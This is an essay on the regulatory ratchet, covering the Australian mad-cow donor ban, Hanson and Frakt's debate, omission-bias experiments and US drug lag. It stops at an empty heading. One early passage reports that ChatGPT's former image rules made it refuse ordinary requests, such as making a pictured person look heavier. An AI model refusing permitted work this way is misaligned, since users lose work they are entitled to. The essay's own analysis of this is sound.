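# Why safety restrictions tighten after incidents and seldom loosen

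## The claim that restrictions rise after incidents and do not fall

Governments, professions and companies tend to add safety restrictions after something goes visibly wrong. Some economists and lawyers argue that these restrictions stay in place whether or not they still do any good, largely because the people who would gain from their removal cannot know it. Critics have made this complaint about drug approval, nuclear power and airport screening, and more recently about the limits that AI companies place on their models.

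Australia kept a restriction on blood donation for years after the epidemic that prompted it had faded. From December 2000 Lifeblood, which collects blood there, turned away anyone who had spent more than six months in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 1996. British beef in those years could carry "mad cow disease", and the human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), is fatal. The ban made sense when it began. Lifeblood's *UK blood donation ‘mad cow’ rule has changed* explains that vCJD can incubate unnoticed for many years and that no test can find it in donated blood. But British deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and doctors recorded only two cases worldwide between 2015 and 2022, according to the Kirby Institute's *Evidence shows virtually zero risk of ‘mad cow’ from blood donation*. The ban lasted until July 2022. By then the institute's researchers put the chance of a recipient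 catching vCJD at about 1 in 1.4 billion, and they predicted that lifting the ban would bring in 58,000 extra donations a year.

Lifeblood's *Removal of UK-donor deferral for variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* reports that almost 68,000 came in the first six months. Some of that was probably a temporary increase, since Lifeblood had contacted the excluded donors directly and run a media campaign. Even so, the ban had kept out a large supply of blood for years, and no hospital could have identified a particular bag it lacked because of the ban.

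Part of the caution over vCJD came from the earlier AIDS disaster. *Insights into the Management of Emerging Infections*, a history of the vCJD blood rules in Britain and the United States, describes how British haemophilia doctors invoked AIDS when they demanded imported plasma. The health minister, Frank Dobson, agreed in February 1998. He called the risk hypothetical but said the fear was real among patients who had already caught HIV and hepatitis C from clotting products.

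### Terms

A *restriction* is a rule, limit or technical block meant to prevent harm, whether a government, a profession or a company sets it. A *ratchet* is a pattern in which restrictions tighten after incidents and do not loosen during quiet periods. A *forgone benefit* is a good that a restriction prevents or delays, such as the blood Australia did not collect because of its donor ban. *Over-restriction* means blocking or delaying something whose benefit exceeds its harm, and *under-restriction* means allowing something whose harm exceeds its benefit. A sensible restriction can become excessive even if its wording stays the same. The donor ban was easy to defend in 2000, when nobody knew how large the epidemic would get, but very hard to defend by 2020.

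Companies also forgo benefits when they restrict their models. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why the company relaxed its rules on what images ChatGPT would make. Jang observed that broad restrictions always feel safest, and that staff who fear the worst case rarely consider the good uses they prevent. The earlier rules had led the model to refuse a request to make the person in a picture look heavier. Each such refusal does very little harm, which is partly why the total is so easy to ignore.

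Much of the literature on drugs calls under-restriction a "Type I error" and over-restriction a "Type II error", but writers are inconsistent, so each use needs checking. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a true default assumption and a Type II error is the acceptance of a false one, so the labels depend on which assumption is the default. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), count approval of a bad drug as Type I and rejection of a good one as Type II. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, on the US Food and Drug Administration, follows the same convention. Williams (2018), writing about the same agency, reverses the labels, as does Kaivanto (2025) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, where a Type I error means wrongly stopping an innovation. In the same list as their drug example, Carpenter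 and Ting also class a family agency's breakup of a healthy household as Type I, although the agency has intervened too much. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, instead call the over-regulation of minor risks a "false positive".

### Hanson's argument and Frakt's objection

The economist Robin Hanson set out the ratchet argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2010, when politicians were calling for stronger drilling rules during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Hanson asked when anyone had last proposed weakening a rule because nothing had gone wrong for a long time, and gave hairdressing as an example of a field with no big disaster in recent memory. Hanson argued that people will occasionally make a large mistake in any activity the law leaves open to them. If each mistake tightens the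 rules and a long run without mistakes never loosens them, the rules can only get stricter. On this argument, anyone who approves of that pattern might as well ask for much stricter rules now, since they will come eventually. Anyone who cannot imagine a quiet spell long enough to justify loosening is in effect asking for the strictest possible rule, which is probably a ban.

Hanson expected most readers to dislike that conclusion and to question the reactions that led to it. The argument is about consistency and leaves open whether any actual rule is too strict. *Regulation Ratchet*, an earlier Overcoming Bias post from the time of the credit crunch, states explicitly that a ratchet means the trend over time is wrong, whatever the level of regulation. It suggests that ratchets occur because, after a crisis, people believe regulators could have foreseen it, feel that something must be done,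 and accept whatever is proposed.

Austin Frakt, a health economist, replied that the argument was logically sound but empirically false. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* describes how restrictions weaken when special interests work against them, when an administration enforces them laxly, or when technology changes and an unchanged rule no longer applies to what people do. Frakt's main example was finance, where US rules had loosened for decades before the 2008 crash.

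Hanson added a clarification to the post the same day. He said that rules do sometimes weaken and that many factors influence them. He was claiming only that one factor, whether there has been a recent disaster, often pushes rules in a single direction, and that other biases might cancel its effect. This claim is much narrower and harder to test, because a rule that loosens no longer counts as evidence against it.

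Frakt's second answer is better because it addresses the smaller claim directly. In The Incidental Economist's *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, Frakt argued that banking rules had loosened because the United States had gone so long without a severe slump that people came to think tight rules unnecessary. In that setting, Congress repealed the Glass–Steagall Act, the Depression-era law that separated deposit-taking banks from investment banks. One of Frakt's readers added that some medical techniques had become so much safer that the reader's specialty dropped part of the monitoring it used to require. Frakt conceded that rules may tighten more easily than they loosen.

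Legal scholars have had much the same dispute about finance. Romano, in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues that Congress legislates in a crisis, adopts ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly, and then cannot easily repeal them because US checks and balances protect existing law. Repeated crises therefore produce a one-way ratchet. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, finds a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in the same kind of legislation. In his account, the financial industry usually out-lobbies investors, who are many and scattered. A crash gives some ambitious politician a reason to organise them, and a strict law passes. Then attention fades, enforcement weakens and the industry gets the law cut back. Coffee (2018) reports that US financial rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012.

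Coffee was right that the rules would weaken after 2012. This is still compatible with a ratchet if each round of weakening leaves the rules stricter than they were before the crash. Coffee's mechanism also suggests that a ratchet is more likely when the people a restriction harms are not organized to oppose it. Banks know exactly what a capital rule costs them and employ people to say so, whereas patients who might have received Australian blood did not know that they were a group.

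The total volume of law is not enough to show whether restrictions rise after incidents and do not fall. When Econlib (2010) reposted Hanson's argument, one reader cited the loosening of the 1990s, and another replied that the repeal of Glass–Steagall was a single reduction in a decade of growth. *Regulatory Review Commission + Regulatory Budget = A Diet for Better, More Effective Regulations*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gives the second reader some support. It finds that the US federal code has grown to more than 2.5 times its 1970 size, with only a few brief dips. But a word count measures only length, and a long rule full of exemptions can be looser than a short one. The growth also does not show that incidents caused it. In June 2026, Hanson gave a quite different explanation on Overcoming Bias, which does not involve incidents and treats excess regulation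 as a by-product of central governments that grew powerful in order to fight wars.

The claim that restrictions rise after incidents also has exceptions. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, point to mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have led to little change, and to the American acid rain programme of 1990 as a large change that did not follow a crisis. Their case studies cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules, because they chose cases in which the rules changed.

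### A small model of strictness

An invented illustration, with numbers from no real industry, shows how much depends on whether anything comes off in quiet years. Let L be the strictness of the restrictions on some activity, in steps. The chance of an incident in a given year is

0.5 × 0.8^L

With no restrictions, an incident happens every two years on average, and each step of restriction cuts the chance of one by a fifth. Restrictions tighten by one step after each incident and loosen by a tenth of a step every year, whether or not an incident occurs.

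Strictness rises on average while the yearly chance of an incident is above 0.1 and falls when it is below. It therefore settles near L = ln 0.2 / ln 0.8, or about 7.2, where 0.5 × 0.8^L = 0.1. At that level, incidents happen about once a decade, and ten years of loosening removes the one step that an incident adds.

If the yearly loosening is removed and everything else stays the same, strictness never settles, but it rises much more slowly over time because each step makes the next incident rarer. The average wait for an incident is 2 years at L = 0, about 19 years at L = 10 and about 173 years at L = 20. Strictness takes some 67 years on average to reach 10 and nearly 690 to reach 20. This makes the ratchet hard to test, because someone who watched the activity for thirty years in the middle of that climb might see no change and conclude that the restrictions had settled. A flat line over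 a few decades is weak evidence either way, and a better test is whether anyone ever loosens the restrictions.

Once strictness settles, the incident rate depends only on how people react, which is one step up per incident and a tenth of a step down per year. If the underlying danger doubles, so that the formula starts from 1.0, strictness settles at about 10.3 instead of 7.2, but incidents still come once a decade. The formula does not include forgone benefits. A system that tightens and loosens in this way can settle at a level far too strict or far too lax, so loosening alone does not show that a restriction ended up at the right level.

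### When unequal reactions are reasonable

Hanson saw a clear bias in tightening restrictions after a disaster but not loosening them after a period without one. Some of this difference is statistically justified, because a rare event provides more information than its absence.

Suppose the yearly chance of an incident is either 20% or 2%, but nobody knows which. An incident is ten times as likely under the higher rate (0.20 / 0.02), so one incident multiplies the odds on the higher rate by ten. A quiet year is only 1.225 times as likely under the lower rate (0.98 / 0.80), so it takes between eleven and twelve quiet years to cancel one incident (ln 10 / ln 1.225 ≈ 11.3). Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would be 91% sure of the higher rate just after the incident, 78% sure after five quiet years, and roughly evenly split after eleven. This person should want about a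 decade of slow loosening after a sharp tightening, which is close to the pace of the strictness model that settles.

Economists have made the same point about the 2008 crash. In the NBER's *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation*, Laura Veldkamp notes that even another fifty years without a crisis would not erase 2008 from a sensible estimate of the risk. In *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020) model an economy in which people estimate risks from the data they have seen, and one extreme event changes their beliefs for a long time. They study output and employment, so their work supports the statistical argument but not any particular regulation. For nuclear power, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated that the 2011 accident raised the estimated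 risk of a core meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. Their method gives recent accidents more weight than a simple average would.

So far, this justifies only slow loosening, since enough years without an incident would still bring the estimated risk down. But the restriction may itself be the reason there are no incidents. If it prevents nine incidents out of ten, the two possible yearly rates fall from 20% and 2% to 2% and 0.2%. A year without an incident then favours the lower rate by a factor of only 0.998 / 0.98, or about 1.018, so it takes about 126 such years to cancel the evidence from the original incident. If the restriction prevented every incident, years without one would give no information about how dangerous the activity would be without the restriction.

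So even a thoughtful regulator can learn almost nothing from decades without incidents, because the restrictions may have prevented them. Hanson's question about hairdressing works because hairdressing has few restrictions that could explain its safety. For a heavily restricted activity, regulators need other evidence, such as data from a country without the restriction, a trial, or a direct measurement of the hazard. Regulators reviewing the Australian donor ban were lucky to have such evidence. The relevant decline occurred among people in Britain who had eaten the beef, and no rule about Australian donors could have caused it.

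### Three explanations for a restriction that stays

A restriction that remains after the alarm that led to it has faded may still prevent enough harm to justify the benefits lost, in which case keeping it is not a failure. The hazard may be as large as people feared, or the possible harm so great that even a 2% chance justifies considerable inconvenience.

Alternatively, a restriction may persist because nobody has measured the benefits it prevents, and the people it hurts do not know they are losing out. If so, a good measurement should change minds, and the restriction should loosen fairly soon after the measurement is published.

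Another possible explanation is that officials know what benefits a restriction prevents but risk blame if they remove it. An official who lifts a ban will have to answer for the next incident, but no one has to answer for the benefits lost by keeping it. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting, would add to this problem. If so, publishing figures on the lost benefits would achieve little by itself, and restrictions would loosen only once a legislature, an outside panel or another country's example took some of the responsibility off the official.

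These explanations can all be true at once, and in the Australian case they are hard to separate. The ban probably did more good than harm in its early years. The study that supported lifting it estimated how many donations were being lost, and it gave the authorities published evidence to cite if anything went wrong. Ireland had also lifted its own ban before Australia did.

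## Experiments on who is blamed for harm

If officials keep restrictions because they fear blame, people must blame them more for harm caused by lifting a restriction than for equal harm caused by keeping it, as omission bias implies. Psychologists began testing for this bias in earnest around 1990, mostly with invented stories. Large replications have supported much of what they found, but one famous result did not replicate.

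### Acting and failing to act

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published the best-known experiments, on vaccination, in 1990. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and each person gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything below 10. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people answered well below 9. The reluctant ones would accept about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, half the risk from the disease, and some would accept none. In the original paper, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, people became even more reluctant when told that the vaccine deaths would occur in a special risk group, although the overall risk was the same and nobody could test who was in the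 group.

People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the experimenters told them that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. So they seem to have objected less to acting than to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. An official who lifts a restriction usually risks harming people who would otherwise have been safe, since the people harmed are rarely the ones who benefit.

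Some evidence comes from real parents. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed 200 surveys about the whooping cough vaccine and got 103 usable replies. Omission bias was associated with resistance to the vaccine. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) reports that parents who objected to DPT, the combined vaccine that covers whooping cough, would tolerate 2.4 vaccine deaths per 10,000, while parents who vaccinated would tolerate 5.4. Asch's respondents were not typical, because they subscribed to a magazine that had printed articles on both sides of the dispute, and parents who had already refused the vaccine may have chosen answers to match that decision. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* addresses blame more directly, reporting that parents with a stronger omission bias expected to feel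 more culpable if the vaccine had side effects.

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb disputed that the vaccination studies showed a general bias. Critics have objected that vaccination is a morally complicated example, and that asking people to balance tiny probabilities is a poor substitute for asking whether they would vaccinate. Some also suspected that the effect appears only when the same person compares both versions of a story.

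Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, addressed most of these objections by replicating an older experiment unrelated to vaccines. In the story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version he recommends the salad dressing that contains it, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Each of the 313 participants read only one version. Those who read about the recommendation judged the player more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. A gap of 0.45 means that about two thirds of the people judging the act are harsher than the average person judging the omission. However, participants attributed slightly more regret to the player who kept quiet.

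*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 samples and found the same figure, 0.45. The interval was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there was some sign that weaker results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, as one would expect if officials are cautious mainly because of how others will judge them.

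People who decide on behalf of others do not always prefer inaction. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu that killed 10% and a vaccine that killed 5%. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves, though none of them had to face the family of someone the vaccine had killed. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov also discuss claims that people are sometimes biased towards action.

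Omission bias alone cannot explain why restrictions tighten more easily than they loosen. Imposing a restriction is also an act, and it harms the people who lose the benefit of what it restricts, so an official who simply disliked causing harm by acting would be slow both to add restrictions and to remove them. An incident makes adding them easier because the harm of doing nothing is on the news, while the harm a new restriction will do has not happened yet and may never be traced to it.

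Once the restriction is in force, attachment to the status quo may add to the bias toward inaction, though experiments disagree about how far the two are separate. In 1992 Ritov and Baron found that when keeping things as they were required action and changing them did not, people favoured the change. This suggests that most of what looks like attachment to the status quo is a preference for doing nothing. Two years later, however, Baron and Ritov did find a separate preference for the status quo. If the preference is for inaction, a rule that expires unless someone renews it should be easier to lose than one that stays until someone repeals it.

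### Judging a decision by how it turned out

An official who lifts a restriction may make a sound decision that still ends in harm. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people allow for that. They gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

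The original study had a very small sample of twenty students, who saw both versions of each case, so many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. This is probably the most reliable of the findings in this literature that bear on officials.

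Judging a decision by its outcome is often sensible. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that if an outsider does not know what the official knew, a disaster is some evidence that the official missed a warning. They therefore gave their students all the odds the physician knew. Real inquiries seldom have such clear odds, which leaves more room for both reasonable inference and bias.

Outcome bias should help bold officials as much as it hurts them, since good luck should earn undeserved praise. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, 62 students compared two investors who ended up with the same profit, one by switching shares and one by staying put. When the other choice would have paid more, 42 students thought the investor who had stayed put would feel better. When the other choice would have paid less, 36 thought the one who had switched would feel better and 24 chose the one who had stayed,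 a difference small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence that people may give extra credit for acts that go well. But someone who lifts a restriction gets that credit only if people know what would have happened otherwise. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) found that such knowledge could reverse a judgment. People rated changing a production process above leaving it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have done even better. For most restrictions that stay in force, no one ever learns what would have happened if they had been lifted.

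### Visible victims

A common explanation for why restrictions tighten and seldom loosen is that people respond more to a victim with a name and a face than to a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) is the usual source for this claim. Experimenters paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read facts about hunger in Africa, while others saw a picture of a little girl and a short description of her. Half the participants first read a short lesson saying that people respond more to individuals than to numbers. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 after seeing the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics. With the lesson, they gave $1.36 and $1.26, so it reduced giving to the girl without noticeably increasing giving in response to the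 statistics.

That result does not appear to be reliable. If it were, it would discourage anyone who hoped that publishing forgone benefits would change minds. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and records it as failed. They found that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the original study. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had put the average correlation between identifying the victim and giving at 0.05, and when Maier's group corrected those data for unpublished results, it fell to 0.002.

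The ratchet argument therefore should not rely on sympathy for identified victims, and it may not need to. In the donation experiments, everyone knew that both identified and unidentified victims existed, and the experiments tested which kind they cared about. With a forgone benefit, such as the blood Australia did not collect, nobody knows who the victims are, so even fair-minded people cannot respond to them. Small and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, which is closer to the situation of an official who signed the decision. The failed replication concerned donations and did not test that result.

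### Why taking a safeguard away may look worse than never adding it

A country that removes a safeguard may run the same risk as one that never had it, but omission bias counts against the government that removed it, because that government acted. It has probably also had to explain why, and the honest explanation is often that the safeguard cost too much for the harm it prevented.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to that kind of reasoning. They call trading something sacred, such as a life, for money a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who could pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator for spending it on other needs. They also thought worse of an administrator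 who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children who both needed a liver, participants thought better of the administrator for taking a long time to decide.

This evidence suggests that a regulator takes a risk merely by commissioning a careful study of what a safeguard costs per life saved. The comparison with the two children suggests that regulators could avoid this risk by weighing lives against other lives rather than against money. The reviewers of Australia's donor ban could weigh a remote chance of infection against patients' need for blood, and money was barely a factor. The harm from airport queues is harder to express in lives.

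People often never weigh the case for removing something because removal doesn't occur to them. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues showed this in *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (2021). In one experiment, 197 people had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They earned a dollar for succeeding and lost ten cents for every brick they added, so the best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41% did so when the instructions didn't mention that removing pieces was free, compared with 61% when they did. The researchers also reviewed 651 suggestions for improving a university that its new president had received, and 11% involved removing something.

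So a committee that meets after an accident to ask how to make the activity safer will probably add rules, even if an existing rule contributed to the accident. But overlooking the option of removing a rule is a milder fault than rejecting it, and a single line of instructions corrected much of the oversight. No participant in these experiments judged an official who had removed a safeguard, so the claim that people judge removal more harshly is an inference from the combined results.

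### Politicians and regulators who expect complaints

Political scientists reached a similar view of officials without experiments. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters notice losses more than gains. The tactics Weaver listed include keeping a politically dangerous choice off the agenda, passing it to someone else, finding a scapegoat and joining whichever side is about to win. Politicians may even give up discretion so that nobody can hold them responsible for how they use it. Weaver's argument is consistent with officials leaving old restrictions in place, and with the idea that an outside panel makes it easier to lift them.

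Clare Leaver turned a version of this idea into a formal model in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) and tested it on the state commissions that set electricity prices in the United States. When a utility's costs may have fallen, the commission must decide whether to reopen its prices. If the commission cuts prices while costs are still high, the utility protests and the mistake becomes public. If it wrongly leaves prices alone, the utility has good reason to keep quiet and customers do not know they are overpaying. A commissioner who wants to look competent therefore errs on the side of the utility, even without any sympathy for it. This tendency should be weaker among commissioners with long terms, who have less need to impress anyone soon.

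Leaver found that commissions with longer terms held more price reviews and that households in their states had lower bills. Under the rival theory, that industry gradually captures its regulators, short terms would be better and longer terms would lead to fewer reviews and higher bills. The evidence is a correlation between states, which may differ in other ways, but it comes from decisions made by real officials.

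In Leaver's case, fear of complaints made regulators too lenient towards the industry. The model yields excess caution only where the people hurt by leniency can complain more loudly than the people hurt by strictness. That may well describe a drug regulator, whom the public blames for a drug that kills, or a doctor worried about a lawsuit, but it describes a banking regulator much less well. A refused company can complain too, so knowing that officials avoid blame is not enough by itself to predict whether a given restriction will be too strict or too lenient.

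Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage, so by their figures the government spends far too little on it. This finding is harder to reconcile with a simple account of excess caution.

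People saved from a flood by a levee are as hard to identify as people who die for lack of a drug. If voters cannot see prevented harm, politicians have little reason to add safeguards before a disaster or to maintain them through a long quiet spell, which is roughly what Frakt said had happened to banking rules. Politicians would still act in a burst after each disaster, but the resulting protection would not necessarily be too high, and before the disaster it would probably be too low. Governments pay for preparation out of the public budget, whereas they can impose a restriction and leave most of the burden to companies or patients, so voters' indifference to prevention may discourage spending on levees more than it discourages new rules.

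### Coal mines after a disaster

The evidence above does not establish whether the benefits of tightening safety rules after a disaster outweigh the drawbacks. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this for American mines in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*. They reason that a mine can put labour into digging coal or into safety, and that after a disaster nearby, an accident has harsher consequences for any mine in the area because the public is angrier and the authorities are readier to call it negligent. A disaster at one mine should not change the rock in another, so if the second mine's output and accidents change afterwards, these harsher consequences are the likely reason.

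They followed underground mines quarter by quarter from 2000. They counted any accident that killed at least five people as a disaster and excluded the five mines where disasters happened. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state produced 11% less coal per hour of work. Accidents that caused neither death nor permanent disability fell by 18%, and deaths fell by 80%. They warn against taking the 80% figure at face value, because deaths in these states had already been unusually low in some quarters before the disaster. Census data, which cover only four of the disasters, show over 40% more managers in the state's coal industry by the second year, so the mines may have hired people to supervise safety.

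Federal inspectors did not step up their visits to these neighbouring mines. They made 31% more visits to mines where a worker had died in the year after the death, but minor accidents there fell by only 14% in the second year, and deaths and output did not change significantly. Fear of being the next disaster seems to have changed mines' behaviour more than inspections did. Comparing states cannot detect nationwide effects of a disaster, such as new federal law, so the study shows how mines behaved but provides little evidence on whether the rules themselves tightened and stayed tight.

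Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no remaining effect on any type of accident more than two years after the disaster. Output per hour seems to have stayed lower, although that estimate is only marginally significant. If it is right, the mines remained less productive even after the gain in safety had ended.

The paper concludes that the extra safety cost too much even in the second year, when the benefit was clearest. It values the avoided deaths and injuries at $1.93 per hour worked, using $6.5 million for a life, and puts the labour needed to make up the lost coal at $4.84, or 2.51 times as much. It describes this ratio as conservative, partly because deaths probably fell by less than 80%. The result depends on the value placed on a life. On the paper's figures, the extra safety would have paid for itself at about $17.7 million per life, nearly twice the top of the $4 million to $9 million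 range from which the $6.5 million was chosen.

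## Drug approval in the United States since thalidomide

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Critics of excessive restriction cite this rule more than any other, and economists have argued about its cost for half a century. The FDA has had to check new drugs for safety since 1938, but most of the dispute concerns a law Congress passed in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

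### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative, sold in West Germany from 1957, that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It left about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe, with missing limbs or other severe defects. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept rejecting the company's U.S. application as incomplete. She had to keep doing so because the law at the time let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Meanwhile, the company had given American doctors millions of tablets as experimental samples, and the drug harmed at least 17 American children.

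Congress had been holding hearings on drug prices and advertising since the late 1950s. Wardell and Lasagna judge in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that these hearings would almost certainly not have led to a law without thalidomide. After the disaster, the Kefauver–Harris amendments passed unanimously. They required companies to prove that a drug was safe and to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it worked. The FDA now had to approve each drug, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. Companies also had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, obtain the subjects' consent and report side effects.

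Critics have long pointed out that thalidomide was a safety failure, while the amendments' main new requirement concerned effectiveness. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believed the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect. They may be right about approval, but the American victims got the drug as experimental samples, which the amendments did restrict.

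### Peltzman's estimate

The average number of new drugs fell from 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of the fall the amendments had caused and whether it had left patients worse off.

Peltzman built a model of the drug market as it was before 1962, when a drug took about two years to develop. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model assumed that a larger market for prescription drugs would lead companies to spend more on research and so produce more new drugs two years later. The model matched the earlier record well, and Peltzman then used it to predict the number of new drugs in later years. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, while the actual number was 16.

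If the missing 25 drugs had all been useless, their absence would have been a benefit. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients gradually abandon a drug that does not work, so if the law was screening out bad drugs, new drugs should have held their sales better after 1962. They did not, and drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) puts the largest part of that cost, sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented, at a net $300–400 million a year.

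Something other than the amendments may have slowed innovation. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries, or thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is partial evidence against these explanations, since the number of new American drugs fell by 54% relative to British ones. But Britain had no equivalent law on effectiveness until later, and its companies sold to a different market, so the comparison cannot completely isolate the amendments' effect.

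I find the use of sales to judge whether drugs work harder to defend.

Many ailments improve on their own, so a doctor who sees patients recover may keep prescribing a useless pill for years. The amendments also made the FDA re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 that review had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, so the old market had evidently failed to remove many ineffective drugs. According to another Cato Institute article, published in 1977, manufacturers made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser.

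### Counting the deaths from delay

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where medicine was similar but drugs were approved faster. Useful drugs often reached British patients years earlier, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". Wardell and Lasagna found little sign that faster approval had caused more poisonings in Britain. In one North American hospital study of more than 6,000 patients, treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from slower approval. They also noted that Britain was better at detecting harm once a drug was on sale, which probably made its faster approvals safer.

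American specialists often did not know about drugs that were available abroad but not in the United States. When Wardell surveyed doctors in Rochester, New York, only six of 45 in the relevant specialties had heard of salbutamol, an asthma drug widely used in Britain. Wardell and Lasagna also observed that medicine had ways, however flawed, of estimating the total harm drugs did but no comparable way of estimating their total benefit.

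Beta blockers, which slow the heart, became the best-known example of deaths from the lag in drug approval. Wardell later estimated that one of them, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Such an estimate is the number of patients who could take a drug, multiplied by the share it would save and the years of delay.

Suppose that 300,000 Americans a year survive a heart attack and could take a beta blocker. In a Norwegian trial of timolol, published in April 1981, 16.2% of patients on placebo died, compared with 10.4% of those on the drug. At those rates, treating all 300,000 would save about 17,500 lives. In a large American trial of propranolol, published the next year, the death rates were 9.8% and 7.2%, which would mean 7,800 lives saved. If half the eligible patients took the drug, both estimates would halve.

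The starting date matters even more. Timolol went on sale in Britain in June 1974, and the FDA approved it for heart attack survivors in November 1981. Counting from the British launch gives between 58,000 and 129,000 deaths. Counting from the Norwegian trial, which showed that timolol saved such patients, gives between 4,600 and 10,200. The larger range assumes that American doctors would have prescribed timolol to heart attack survivors for seven years before anyone had shown that it helped them.

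The estimate of deaths from the delay also ignores a substitute, propranolol, which doctors could already prescribe because the FDA had approved it in the late 1960s for disordered heart rhythms. A fair count would also subtract the harm that the delay prevented by keeping drugs out. Practolol itself damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay almost certainly caused deaths, but any single total is only an estimate.

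### Blame or reputation

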